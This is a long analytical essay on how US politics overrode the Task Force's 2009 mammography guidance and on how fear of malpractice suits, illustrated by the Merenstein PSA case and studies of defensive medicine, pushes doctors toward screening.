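The estimate had hardly changed since 1997, when the NIH panel put the reduction at 16%. Experts drew different conclusions from roughly the same number: the NIH panel concluded that women should decide for themselves, NCI's board thought it prudent to screen, and the Task Force graded the test B in 2002 and C in 2009. Their disagreement was mostly about whether a small chance of avoiding death justifies a large chance of a false alarm.

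### From the announcement to the statute

The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging responded at once that "a great many women" would die needlessly if Congress wrote the new advice into the health bill, as AuntMinnie's *ACR* (2009) reported. They pointed out that the panel included no radiologist, oncologist or breast surgeon, and asked Congress to leave the guidance out of the bill and change how the Task Force chose its members. Radiologists earn money from mammograms, but they were right about the bill, under which a C grade would leave women in their forties without a guarantee of free screening.

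The American Cancer Society also kept recommending yearly mammograms from age 40. Its chief medical officer, Otis Brawley, said that its experts had reviewed virtually the same data, plus some more, and that reasonable experts could reach different conclusions about the risks and benefits. He had also been cautious about the evidence in 1997, when, as an NCI official, he said that anyone who called it obvious that mammography saved women in their forties was lying to the public.

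The American Medical Association, the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians supported the Task Force, but obstetricians' and radiologists' organisations opposed it.

Within three days, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius had distanced the government from its own panel. The Washington Times (2009) reported that she told women to "keep doing what you have been doing for years" and said she would be very surprised if any insurer changed its coverage. Phil Gingrey, a Republican congressman who had practised as an obstetrician for 26 years, called the guidance a first step towards rationing care by cost and warned that the health bill would give it the force of law. Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat, dismissed this as a political game.

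Ned Calonge, who chaired the Task Force, appeared before a House subcommittee on 2 December. Diagnostic Imaging's *Senate OKs mammo mandate; preventive services chief says message was distorted* quotes him as saying that the panel's communication of its advice for women aged 40 to 49 "was poor". The panel reworded its summary to say that starting before 50 should be an individual decision that considers the woman's circumstances and values. Calonge added that many women, perhaps most, would choose to start at 40, and that the Task Force supported them. The grade was still a C, so the new wording did not change insurance coverage.

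That night, according to Walker, the Senate approved without a recorded vote a proposal by David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, to disregard the new guidance. It was added to Mikulski and Snowe's larger amendment, which required insurers to cover preventive services for women, including a yearly mammogram from age 40. The Senate passed the larger amendment on 3 December by 61 to 39. Budget officials estimated that the required benefits would cost $940 million over ten years.

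Vitter's text became part of the law. Under it, the Task Force's current breast screening recommendations are "the most current other than those issued in or around November 2009". Robertson (2015) explains in the FactCheck.org article *Mammography and the ACA, Redux* that this restored the 2002 recommendations. Their B grade made mammograms free for women in their forties from autumn 2010, in plans subject to the coverage rule.

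In May 2010, Vitter then asked the health department to take the 2009 recommendations off its website and stop promoting them (Silva, 2010, *HHS urged to pull controversial mammography advice*). The College of Radiology applauded the request. The law already guaranteed free mammograms, so taking the advice down would only have made it harder for women to learn that an expert panel considered the benefit small.

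### Why it was easy

A 43-year-old woman who read that she might have to pay for her mammogram could see what she stood to lose. So could members of Congress who had survived breast cancer, such as Sue Myrick, a North Carolina Republican who joined the objections in 2009. But women who would have avoided a biopsy or needless treatment through less screening had no way to know they would benefit.

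Legislators therefore faced the same lopsided risk of blame as doctors. A senator who votes against free mammograms may be blamed for a death, while one who votes for them is unlikely to hear from a woman who had a needless biopsy as a result. In the terms used earlier, a vote in favor had a high cover value. It also cost the senators nothing, because insurers would pay and pass the expense on to employers and people who pay premiums. Even if opponents had wanted to object to the expense, $94 million a year was a tiny sum in a debate about the whole health system.

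The timing also made the guidance easier to override. Opponents of the health bill said it would let officials ration care, and the Task Force gave them an example in the middle of the debate. Democrats could answer the charge by voting for mammograms. Republicans could defend mammograms and still oppose the bill, and most did. Only three voted for the Mikulski amendment, although a Republican had written the clause that protected screening at 40. Because the Senate adopted that clause without a recorded vote, no senator had to defend the Task Force or explain in public why its evidence should not count.

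Cost had played no part in the panel's decision. Calonge told the subcommittee that the panel had considered only how well the test worked, and that it had settled the language in mid-2008, before the presidential election. But once Congress proposed to tie insurance coverage to the grades, people naturally read them as decisions about money. Steven Woolf, a former Task Force member, and Doug Campos-Outcalt, who worked with the panel on behalf of family doctors, argued in 2013 that this link exposed the panel to political pressure. They thought legislators had good reason to consider more than science when deciding what insurers should cover, and that the panel should only tell them how good the evidence was.

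On that view, part of what Congress did was reasonable. If a C grade means that a woman should decide according to her own values, it makes sense to ensure that she can afford either choice, as all 12 members of the NIH panel had recommended. Mikulski's amendment did this openly by requiring coverage. Vitter's clause achieved much the same result by treating the latest evidence review as if it had never happened, which set a precedent for disregarding a finding whenever its consequences are unwelcome.

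The override probably also expanded access less than its supporters claimed. Most insurers had covered mammograms from age 40 before the law and continued to do so after the 2009 advice, though usually with a charge, according to a lawyer at the National Women's Law Center whom Robertson interviewed. For most women, Congress removed that charge, which matters to people on low incomes, but it did not save coverage that insurers were about to withdraw.

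### The critics' case on the evidence

One of the radiologists' serious arguments was that biology does not change on a woman's fiftieth birthday. The NIH panel had itself noted that breast cancer is about twice as common in women's late forties as in their early forties. A woman of 49 therefore has more in common with a woman of 51 than with one of 40, but the Task Force grouped her with the 40-year-old. Any starting age, including 40, has this problem, but it counts against treating 50 as a natural boundary.

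The College of Radiology also complained that the panel had relied on conflicting computer models and ignored direct evidence from large trials. It was right that the panel used models to choose the two-year interval, but the 15% estimate for women in their forties came from trials, and the radiologists relied on those same trials when they said that screening saves lives. Their stronger point was that the trials may understate the benefit of modern mammograms, for the reasons the NIH panel had given in 1997. If the true reduction were 25%, screening would prevent nearly nine deaths per 10,000 women in their forties over ten years, rather than five. A woman weighing that benefit against a three in ten chance of an abnormal result might still reasonably decide to wait.

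In response to criticism that the panel lacked specialists, Calonge said it had sent drafts to two radiologists, an oncologist and a breast surgeon, among others. Specialists know most about how a test performs and how to treat what it finds, but the panel also had to weigh harms to healthy women, most of whom an oncologist never meets. Outside reviewers can correct technical mistakes without taking over that judgement, though they have less influence than voting members.

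The least convincing charge was about motive. *Misinformation and Facts about Breast Cancer Screening* describes a continuous effort since the 1950s to limit access to screening, probably to save money. It also notes that mammograms alone found 40% of the cancers in a 1970s project that screened more than 275,000 women. This shows that mammography finds tumours doctors cannot feel, but critics may have reasons other than saving money to ask how many of the women lived longer.

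Christine Laine, an internist in the Philadelphia area who followed the new guidance, made the opposite mistake. She told Silva that there was no evidence that screening reduced deaths among women in their forties, although the Task Force had accepted that it did reduce them. Both sides would have argued better if they had kept to the panel's position that the benefit is real but small.

### What happened to screening

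The best-documented change was among women whom the political fight had barely mentioned. Miao Jiang and colleagues examined a random 5% sample of claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, and counted how many women had a screening mammogram each month. AuntMinnie's *USPSTF 2009 mammo recs led to drop in screening rates* (2015) gives the results per 1,000 women:

| Age | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Change, 2009–2012 |
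|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 36.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 | −7% |
| 75–84 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 24.9 | −13% |
| 85–90 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 10.9 | −25% |
| All, 65–90 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 27.5 | 27.2 | −9% |

Screening rose until 2009 and then fell. Price cannot explain the fall, because Medicare paid for mammograms throughout. Pap smears and eye tests, which Medicare also covers, did not decline over the same period. So the guidance, or the uproar about it, probably changed behaviour. The fall was steepest among the oldest women, for whom the Task Force had found too little evidence to make a recommendation.

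Even so, the drop was modest. Among women aged 65 to 74, 36.2 mammograms a month per 1,000 women comes to about 434 a year. If every woman had followed the new advice to go every two years, the figure would have been 500. Some women were therefore having more mammograms than the Task Force advised while others had fewer or none, and the overall rate cannot show which group cut back. The drop could mean that women stopped having unnecessary yearly tests, or that women who already went too seldom stopped going altogether. Jiang and colleagues suspected that confusion and conflicting guidelines contributed heavily to the drop, which would make the second explanation a concern.

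Evidence on women in their forties is less consistent. Researchers using national household surveys found no fall by 2011 in the share of these women who reported a recent mammogram. Surveys rely on people's memory of their last test, so they can miss small changes that show up in claims. The Task Force had also told women under 65 that the benefit was small just before Congress made the test free. If these two effects roughly cancelled out, the rate would stay flat.

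### The advice of 2016 and 2024

Vitter's clause excluded only the recommendations from around November 2009, so the next update would have governed coverage even if it repeated the 2009 advice. In April 2015 the Task Force published a draft with the same C grade for women in their forties. Vitter and 61 other lawmakers from both parties wrote to the health department to object, and Mikulski promised to pursue every legislative option. That December, Congress used a spending law to keep the 2002 advice in force for insurance purposes until the start of 2018, and later spending laws extended that date. The Task Force confirmed the C grade in 2016, but women in their forties could still get free mammograms.

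Meanwhile the American Cancer Society had moved towards the panel's position. In October 2015 it raised the age at which it advised women at average risk to start screening from 40 to 45, with yearly mammograms until 55 and one every two years after that. *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women* notes that the society's guidelines still conflicted with the Task Force's. But after years of telling women to start at 40, the society now accepted that the evidence for screening in the early forties was weaker. Its change drew far less reaction than the 2009 guidance had, and its advice did not determine what insurers had to cover.

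In 2024 the Task Force changed its grade to a B for screening every two years from age 40 to 74. Breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties, and new modelling suggested that starting at 40 would do more good than the panel had previously thought. The new grade guarantees free mammograms from 40, so women in their forties no longer depend on Vitter's clause for them, though it is still in the statute. The main remaining dispute about coverage is how often women can have free mammograms, since the 2002 advice allows yearly tests and the 2024 advice does not.

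Supporters of the override can fairly say that the Task Force eventually recommended the starting age they had wanted. Women in their forties who had free mammograms between 2010 and 2024 were getting a service that the Task Force now considers worthwhile, and some of them are probably alive because of it. But the later recommendation does less to justify how Congress reached its decision. The senators of 2009 did not know that breast cancer would become more common in this age group, they had no better reading of the trials than the Task Force did, and they would have passed the same clause if the later evidence had gone the other way.

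The 2024 grade does not support everything the critics asked for either, since radiologists and breast surgeons still recommend yearly screening from 40 and the Task Force does not. *Screening for Breast Cancer*, a comparison of guidelines, reports that the European Society for Medical Oncology and the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners advise against universal screening at 40 to 49 and recommend deciding case by case, as the Task Force did in 2009.

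### The Task Force since *Kennedy v. Braidwood*

Congress had to pass a law to override the Task Force in 2009, but since the Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling in *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, a Health Secretary has been able to do something similar without one. Employers who objected to the coverage rule had argued that the Constitution did not let a panel of independent volunteers decide what insurers must pay for. The Court rejected the challenge by 6 votes to 3, which preserved free mammograms. It reasoned that the volunteers were not truly independent because the Secretary, a politician, could dismiss them and block their recommendations.

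The present Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., soon used this power. According to the L.A. Times, his department cancelled the panel's July 2025 meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November one, and the department postponed another in March 2026 without explanation. *What's going on with the USPSTF?* (Becker's ASC, 2026) reported that Kennedy called the panel "lackadaisical and negligent" in April. In May he dismissed its chair, John Wong, and vice chair, Esa Davis. In his letters he said he was acting to protect the validity of the Task Force's future work, but *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul* (Luhby, 2026) noted that he did not say what threatened it. Officials told Wong that the previous administration had appointed the pair "prematurely", and invited both to apply again.

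Wong and an earlier chair, Michael Silverstein, said the administration had already stopped the panel from publishing a recommendation in favour of self-testing for cervical cancer. Silverstein feared that the administration was now "coming after our mammograms", according to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026). So far there is more reason to expect pressure towards more screening. The eight members whom Kennedy appointed in September include a radiologist, a gastroenterologist and several cardiologists, and a cancer specialist now chairs the panel. The radiologists had asked in 2009 for specialists to be put on the panel. In October the health department announced a breast screening programme with more than 40 health systems and DenseBreast-info.org, a group that campaigns on breast density. Kennedy said the programme would help women find cancer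 earlier, according to TechTarget's *HHS unveils breast cancer screening initiative*.

The panel is also less able to check such enthusiasm than it was. The federal agency that organises its evidence reviews has lost about 80% of its staff, according to 17 senators who wrote to the department in October to ask how it had chosen the new members. AcademyHealth reports that all 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas the department used to ask candidates to give up the conflicting investments. At the November meeting, some members said that officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation, and they asked to send it back for public comment. The officials replied that the changes were only editorial. Outsiders cannot check this because the department has not published the original text alongside the final version.

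In 2009 anyone could read Vitter's clause and see which recommendation Congress had set aside. The Task Force's advice stayed on its website, although Vitter tried to have it removed, so women could still compare it with what the law required insurers to cover. If a Secretary blocks or rewrites a recommendation before publication, women can't make that comparison.

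## How fear of lawsuits leads doctors to test

A doctor who decides whether to screen a patient faces the same lopsided blame as the senators who voted on mammograms in 2009, and the patient can also sue. Defensive medicine is care that doctors order mainly to lower the risk of a lawsuit. In surveys, most doctors in high-risk specialties say they practise it. Researchers who have measured how doctors' behaviour changes with the risk of a lawsuit have found an effect that is probably real but smaller than the surveys suggest.

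### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that they suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. Any doctor who takes on a patient owes the duty, so disputes are usually about the other three. *Medical Malpractice Implications of PSA Testing for Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (1997) applies these requirements to a man whose doctor never offered him a PSA test. Even if the standard of care required the test, he must show that he has prostate cancer, that he would have agreed to the test, and that it would have improved his outcome.

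Whether the doctor breached the duty depends on the standard of care. In an ordinary accident case, defendants can point to what others in their trade customarily do, but the jury may decide that the whole trade is careless. Peters, a law professor who advised on a recent restatement of malpractice law, cites Judge Learned Hand's warning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" (Peters 2024). Courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors, partly because jurors know little about medicine. Where custom sets the standard, a doctor who does what similar doctors customarily do has met it, and one who departs from custom may have breached it.

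This rule protects doctors who do what most of their colleagues do, whether that means ordering a useless test or omitting it. Fear of lawsuits can tip the majority towards testing. Suppose 40% of doctors order a test because they think it helps patients, and another 15% order it to be safe. Testing is now the custom, at 55%, and the other 45% have a legal reason to order the test too. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of neurosurgeons, describes something similar with back pain, where MRI scans that doctors ordered for legal protection were becoming a standard part of the first assessment. Such a custom is hard to reverse because the first doctors to stop testing take the largest legal risk, even if a new trial supports them.

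### Why missed cancers lead to lawsuits and overdiagnosis does not

A man with advanced cancer whose doctor never tested him can point to an obvious injury and a date when the doctor could have acted. He has probably also heard for years that early detection saves lives. The radiologist Leonard Berlin blames this message, which is also used to persuade women to have mammograms, for much of the litigation over them. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists overestimate mammography malpractice risk*, he says that women who believe mammograms save lives are more likely to conclude that they are dying because a radiologist missed their cancer.

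An overdiagnosed man usually believes the operation saved him, and he would struggle to prove in court that it was unnecessary. He might sue over complications, especially if nobody warned him of the risk, but he is unlikely to sue the doctor for ordering the blood test that found the cancer.

An invented example shows what this does to a doctor's incentives. Suppose a patient who goes without a test has a 0.1% chance of later turning up with advanced cancer. If that happens, there is a 10% chance that he sues, and a suit costs the doctor $500,000. The expected cost of omitting the test is

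**0.001 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $50 per patient**

The doctor loses nothing by ordering the test, because an insurer pays for it and the patient bears any harm. The test is therefore worth $50 to the doctor as protection against a lawsuit, whether or not it helps the patient.

A doctor who omitted the test for 2,000 such patients would have only a one in five chance of being sued. The doctor would still have a reason to test them all, because nobody can tell in advance which patient will sue.

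The $500,000 stands for everything the doctor loses. Malpractice insurance pays most awards, so much of the loss is time, distress, reputation and higher premiums. Doctors may also overestimate the risk of a suit. In a 2006 survey by John Dick and colleagues, radiologists who read mammograms put their chance of a malpractice claim at 35%, about four times the rate of claims they reported, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists overestimate mammo malpractice threat*. A doctor in the invented example who overestimated the chance of a suit fourfold would act as if the legal protection were worth $200.

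### The Merenstein case

The best-known lawsuit over an omitted screening test began with a routine check-up in Virginia on 19 July 1999. Daniel Merenstein, a third-year family medicine resident, saw a well-educated 53-year-old man. In *Winners and Losers* (2004), Merenstein recalls explaining the risks and benefits of prostate screening and recording the conversation in the man's chart. The man did not have the test, and Merenstein never saw him again. The man's next doctor ordered a PSA test without discussing it with him. The result was very high, and he turned out to have incurable prostate cancer.

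The patient sued Merenstein and the residency programme. When the trial opened on 23 June 2003, Merenstein expected him to deny that the conversation had taken place, and thought his notes would show that it had. But the patient's lawyer also argued that Merenstein should have ordered the PSA test without discussing it, because the test carries little risk. Four doctors testified that they did this with men over 50. Merenstein found the testimony convincing, because more than half of doctors probably did the same.

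The defence called national experts, who described the dangers of PSA testing and said all the major medical organisations recommended that doctor and patient weigh the benefits and harms and decide together. In his closing speech, the patient's lawyer attacked evidence-based medicine, which bases care on the best available research, as a way to save money. He urged jurors to teach residency programmes a lesson. On 30 June the jury cleared Merenstein but found his residency programme liable for $1 million.

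Merenstein concluded that the jury had rejected evidence-based medicine and national guidelines. He may be right, but he was a defendant, and jurors do not have to explain their verdicts. They may have wanted an institution to pay for a dying man's care while sparing Merenstein, a trainee. To find the programme liable, they also had to accept that an earlier test would have helped the patient, a claim that Merenstein says the research did not support.

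The guidelines were also less united when Merenstein saw the patient in July 1999 than they were at the trial. *The Liability of Giving Patients a Choice* (Woolf and Krist, 2005) lists the statements that recommended discussing the test with each man. The American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians had published theirs in 1997 and 1998, before the consultation. The American Urological Association had been recommending PSA screening and changed its advice in 2000, and the American Cancer Society and the Task Force published their statements in 2001 and 2002. Merenstein was following the advice of his own specialty's organisation, but a doctor who simply ordered the test could also have cited respectable support.

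The four witnesses probably described local practice accurately. Woolf and Krist cite a 2001 survey in which only 17% of doctors said they would let the patient's preferences decide whether to order a PSA test, and research in which a third of screened men did not know they had been screened. When the legal standard is based on custom, evidence of common practice like this can count for more than evidence about what doctors should do.

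### What changed at the practice

The verdict alarmed many doctors, who predicted that colleagues would stop discussing PSA tests and simply order them. Merenstein said he had already done so in the year before the trial, when he began to see his patients as possible plaintiffs. He also ordered more tests of other kinds.

By chance, researchers were already studying such conversations at the practice where he had trained. Krist, Woolf and Johnson (2007), in *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit*, used data from a trial of written and online guides to PSA testing, which ran from January 2002 to November 2004. It enrolled 497 men aged 50 to 70 who came for a check-up, and 432 of them filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards. Their doctors filled in questionnaires too. The researchers compared visits before the whole practice knew about the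 lawsuit, visits in the six months after the verdict as the news spread, and visits after Merenstein published his article. The patients' answers hardly changed:

| Patients' answers | Before | As the news spread | After the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 180 | 87 | 165 |
| Had substantial control over the decision | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Said the doctor alone decided | 4% | 8% | 7% |
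| Average time on the subject (minutes) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Average number of topics covered | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 76% | 79% | 74% |

The share of men who had a PSA test rose from 84% before the practice learned of the lawsuit to 90% after the article. The share of doctors who said they had made the decision alone also rose, from 3.3% to 11.1%. National surveys showed no similar rise in testing, with 54% of men aged 40 or over tested in 2002 and 52% in 2004.

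The lawsuit may therefore have led doctors to test a few more men, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared at least seven outcomes, so there was a fair chance that one would appear to change by luck. They had not planned the trial to answer this question, and two clinicians had known about the lawsuit since September 2002, well inside the "before" period. Because 84% of men were already having the test, the rate had little room to rise. A questionnaire also can't detect a change in tone, and a doctor who has just seen colleagues lose in court may describe the same risks and benefits in a way that leads more men to agree to the test.

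The doctors kept discussing the decision with their patients, although they had more reason to fear a lawsuit than almost any others in the country. Krist and colleagues concluded that their data on shared decisions did not support the usual account of defensive medicine. Krist was a part-owner of the practice, which could have biased him towards a favourable finding about its doctors, but the men's own answers also support it.

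### What doctors say, and what they do

Surveys suggest a much larger effect. In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become expensive and hard to get. The doctors worked in six specialties in which lawsuits are common, including radiology, obstetrics and emergency medicine, and 824 (65%) replied. Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* reports that 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% described "assurance behaviour", such as ordering extra tests or referring patients to other doctors. When doctors described their most recent defensive act, 43% said they had used an unnecessary scan.

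In the previous three years, 42% of the doctors had also restricted their practice to reduce their risk of being sued, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients who seemed likely to sue. Fear of lawsuits can therefore keep some patients from getting care they need, as well as leading to unnecessary tests.

The survey covered the doctors most exposed to lawsuits, during an insurance crisis, and left out the family doctors who order most PSA tests. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may also be more willing to answer questions about them. And a doctor who orders one needless scan a month can truthfully report practising defensive medicine, so the 93% figure does not measure how many tests doctors order out of fear.

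Researchers studying mammography can compare what radiologists say with what they do. A radiologist who sees something doubtful on a mammogram recalls the woman for more imaging, so one who fears missing a cancer should recall more women. Elmore, Taplin and colleagues (2005) surveyed radiologists in three parts of the United States and matched their answers to their records in *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* According to AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*, 72% of the 124 radiologists in the main analysis said that concern about lawsuits moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended further imaging, and 59% said it increased how often they recommended biopsies.

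Their records did not support this. Recall rates ranged from 1.8% to 26.2%, but the most worried radiologists did not recall more women than the others. Radiologists who had been sued over something other than mammography recalled fewer women (8.9%) than those who had never faced a claim (11.2%). AuntMinnie's *Reading volume, experience affect radiologists' recall rates* reports a similar result from a later study in the Boston area, in which Catherine Giess and colleagues looked at about 61,000 mammograms from 2012 to 2015. The overall recall rate was 9.3%. Radiologists with less than ten years' experience or fewer than 1,250 screening mammograms a year recalled more women, but those who worried about malpractice did not.

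Carl D'Orsi, one of Elmore's co-authors, offered an explanation in AuntMinnie's *Part II*. He thought nearly all the radiologists were reading defensively to some extent, because more than a third had considered giving up mammography over malpractice concerns. If so, comparing American radiologists with one another would show little difference. American radiologists do recall more women than those in other countries, which fits his theory, but differences in training, equipment and national targets could also explain this. To find out whether shared fear matters, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who can't.

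### Patients who cannot sue

The American military health system allows a comparison between patients who can sue their doctors and patients who cannot. In the period that Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied, active-duty service members could not sue over care from military doctors on a base, but they could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families and retired personnel could sue in either place. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the two economists used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 to estimate how immunity from lawsuits affected hospital care.

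They could not simply compare military with civilian hospitals, which differ in many other ways. Instead they subtracted the difference between the two kinds of hospital among patients who could always sue:

**Effect of immunity = (active duty on base − active duty off base) − (others on base − others off base)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that off-base hospitals spend 100 units on each patient, while base hospitals spend 93 on each active-duty patient and 98 on each patient who is not on active duty. Base hospitals then spend 7 units less on active-duty patients and 2 less on the others, so immunity reduces spending by 5 units. This assumes that, without immunity, the gap between hospitals would be the same for both groups. As a check, Frakes and Gruber looked at places where a base hospital closed, which sent active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right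 to sue.

Both methods gave similar estimates. Doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care to patients who could not sue, and did 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no sign that these patients fared worse on measures including deaths and readmissions, though they did not claim to have ruled it out. If the missing tests would have improved treatment, some harm should eventually have appeared, so many of them probably would have been of little use in deciding treatment.

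Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, call their evidence "suggestive". Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than a fee for each test, so removing the risk of a lawsuit might have a different effect outside the military. The study also covers hospital inpatients, whose care carries more legal risk than a check-up, so it does not show how many screening tests family doctors would stop ordering if patients could not sue. Still, it is the strongest evidence here that liability changes how much doctors test, because it doesn't rely on doctors to explain their own motives.

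*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that between 2008 and 2017, emergency doctors admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in places where malpractice claims were more common. Fear of being sued is one possible reason, but those places may also differ in other ways that affect admissions.

Extra care may protect doctors from malpractice claims. Anupam Jena and colleagues compared doctors in seven specialties, and in six of them those who spent more on hospital care faced fewer claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* gives the figures for specialists in internal medicine. The fifth who spent least, about $19,000 per hospital stay, had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the next year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent most, about $39,000. The researchers adjusted for differences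 between patients, but doctors who spend more may also make fewer mistakes or communicate better. If the spending does protect them, it costs about $20,000 more per stay to lower a doctor's yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points, but doctors still have reason to want that protection because somebody else pays for it.

### What it costs nationally

Michelle Mello and colleagues estimated that the malpractice system cost the United States $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4% of health spending. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010), $45.6 billion of this came from defensive medicine, meaning what doctors do to avoid lawsuits. That was eight times the $5.7 billion paid to patients in claims.

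According to McKnight, Mello and colleagues warned that their figures for defensive medicine in particular rested on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations". *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, reports that published estimates of its cost range from $46 billion to $300 billion, with most between $50 billion and $65 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had earlier estimated that doctors order less than 8% of diagnostic procedures mainly for legal protection. None of these figures separates screening from tests on people who are already ill.

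Mello and colleagues thought changing how doctors are paid would probably save more money than changing malpractice law. Defensive medicine accounts for about 2% of health spending, which is a large sum, but it can't be the main reason American health care is expensive.

### How often patients sue over a missing test

Lawsuits like the one against Merenstein seem to be rare. CRICO, which insures doctors at hospitals affiliated with Harvard, counted six claims over a missed or delayed diagnosis of prostate cancer from 2010 to 2014. CRICO's *Damned If You Do?* adds that these claims were generally about what happened after a PSA test or another examination, such as a doctor failing to follow up a result or pass it on to a colleague or the patient. Six claims at one insurer do not give a national rate, but they suggest that doctors worry too much about being sued for omitting the test, and perhaps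 should worry more about how they handle the result.

They also show that ordering a test can expose the doctor to a lawsuit, so it is wrong to assume that ordering costs the doctor nothing. Any test result can be lost or misread, and a man is currently suing Prenuvo, which sells whole-body scans, over warning signs he says it missed. Suppose that in the earlier example one test in 20,000 leads to a $500,000 claim over a mishandled result. Ordering the test then costs the doctor $25 on average, which halves its advantage over omitting it. A doctor with a poor system for tracking results could be legally safer ordering fewer tests.

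Doctors learn about the risk of being sued from other doctors' lawsuits as well as from their own experience. Their own experience alone would give most of them little to fear. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* reports a survey of 128 emergency doctors in Türkiye. Among those with a colleague who had faced a lawsuit, 83% had reconsidered a medical decision because they might be sued, compared with 54% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding may help explain how one Virginia verdict became a warning to family doctors across the United States.

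Fear of lawsuits overlaps with other reasons to test. Woolf and Krist point out that ordering a PSA test without discussion saves time, and that doctors get little or no payment for a long conversation. Many patients arrive expecting the test, and many doctors believe in it. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, a survey of 211 doctors, 37% said they responded to pressure from patients with extra tests, though only 8% had ever faced a lawsuit. Income is another reason to test. The 1997 article on PSA testing cites a lawyer's argument that complaints about defensive medicine are self-serving, because insurers pay for the unnecessary tests and hospitals and laboratories profit from them. Doctors may also find it easier to admit that they fear lawsuits than that they want the fees.

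Some of what doctors call defensive medicine may not come from fear of lawsuits. In interviews for *A qualitative study to understand guideline-discordant use of imaging*, doctors explained why they ordered scans for prostate cancer patients that guidelines advised against. Many mentioned lawsuits, but many also said they were afraid of missing something important. A doctor with complete legal immunity would still dread telling a patient that a test last year might have found the tumour. Part of the protection a test offers doctors is relief from that dread, which no change in the law will remove.

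### Recording the patient's decision

A doctor's simplest protection against a lawsuit is to discuss the test and record the patient's decision. CRICO says doctors can defend a missed diagnosis if they can show a consistent habit, such as discussing PSA tests with every man over 50, or a record of why a particular man chose not to have one. The notes should also show that the patient understood the risk of declining. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), California's highest court held that a doctor who recommends a Pap smear has a duty to explain the danger of refusing it.

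Merenstein had such a record and his programme still lost, so a record doesn't guarantee protection. CRICO's advice comes from an insurer's experience with claims, which is useful but can't show how many lawsuits good notes prevent. The better argument for the conversation is that it helps the patient, whether or not it protects the doctor. At Merenstein's old practice, doctors covered about six topics in five minutes and most men felt they had real control over the decision, yet 84% or more had the test. Doctors can therefore respect patients' choices and still have few untested patients.

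Another approach is to penalise doctors for unnecessary testing. Medicare proposed doing this for PSA tests after the Task Force recommended against routine PSA testing in 2012. In the invented example, a penalty of more than $50 per test would cancel the cover value. It would also give doctors a reason to refuse the test to an informed man who wants it, and they would then face both pressure from an insurer and a possible lawsuit.

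### Guideline safe harbours

A safe harbour is a law that protects doctors from liability if they follow an approved guideline. It would have helped Merenstein if the guideline he followed had been the approved one. It might also help more cautious doctors, since some doctors in the prostate imaging interviews said that guidelines made them feel legally safer when they left out a scan. After their Pennsylvania survey, Studdert and colleagues also recommended guidelines for the situations where doctors most often test defensively. Some proposals to regulate AI would similarly protect developers that pass an outside audit.

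Maine tried safe harbours in four specialties in the 1990s, but doctors rarely used the protection in court, so the experiment provided little evidence about its effect on testing. In the military study, complete immunity lowered inpatient care by only about 5%. Safe harbours would probably have a smaller effect, because they cover only a few guidelines and doctors must prove that they followed them.

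Legislators would also have to choose which guidelines count. In 1997 the urologists recommended PSA screening, while the Task Force and the American College of Physicians recommended against doing it routinely. A law that recognised all of these guidelines would protect doctors whether or not they ordered the test. If the law recognised only the Task Force's, the panel's grades would determine the outcome of lawsuits as well as insurance coverage, and campaigners and politicians would have even more reason to fight over who sits on it.

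### The restatement of 2024

In May 2024, members of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement of malpractice law (*Torts*, 2024). It is the most important recent attempt to reduce the role of custom. Restatements summarise an area of law and often influence courts but don't bind them.

The restatement defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians would regard as competent in comparable circumstances. Customary practice is evidence of competent care, but a jury may in some cases decide that it falls short. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) adds that the restatement encourages courts to consider evidence-based guidelines, but leaves open how to treat guidelines of uneven quality. If a Virginia court had used this standard in 2003, Merenstein's lawyers could have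 argued more easily that discussing the test with the patient was competent care, even if most local doctors skipped that discussion. They could still have lost, because the jury heard about the guidelines and was free to find the four doctors more convincing.

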